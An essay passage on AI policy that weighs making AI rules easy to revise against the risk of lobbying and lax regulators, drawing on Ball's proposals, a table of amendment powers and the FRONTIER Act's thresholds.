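Perhaps AI rules should be easy to undo. Nobody knows which risks will matter in five years, and a mistaken rule that is hard to repeal could hold back useful technology or make officials watch the wrong thing. Thresholds go out of date quickly, and Ball points out that regulating "a model" may become outdated too, because developers update their models almost weekly and future models may learn continuously. Ball expects that society may need a very different system after the transition to advanced AI, which could be stricter or much lighter.

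These are good reasons to make technical requirements easy to change, but they don't justify removing the people who would notice that a requirement is out of date. Ball's own answer is to design a lasting process for solving problems, as a constitution does, instead of a fixed set of solutions. Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models. A company that trains frontier models will probably still be recognisable when the term "training run" no longer means much. One option is to make the parts of the law that are likely to age fastest the easiest to change.

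| Part of the law | Who could change it | A good reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| The office, its access to developers and whistleblower protection | Legislature | The technology no longer poses the risk |
| Thresholds, incident definitions and deadlines | Office, by public rulemaking within statutory limits | A serious incident fell outside the definition |
| Tests and reporting forms | Office, by published guidance | Models have outgrown a test |

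Flexible rules give companies more opportunities to weaken them. The 2010 law that created the CFPB left many details of financial regulation to agencies, and 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the law in the first quarter of 2011. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to Patashnik and Zelizer. The audit board's proposal to drop outside experts shows how a regulator can survive while its new leaders loosen its rules.

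Legislatures can limit that discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds, which would protect companies from a zealous regulator but would not protect the public from a lax one. A more balanced law would let officials move the thresholds in either direction, provided they publish evidence and allow time for objections, and would always cover the developers of, say, the ten most capable models.
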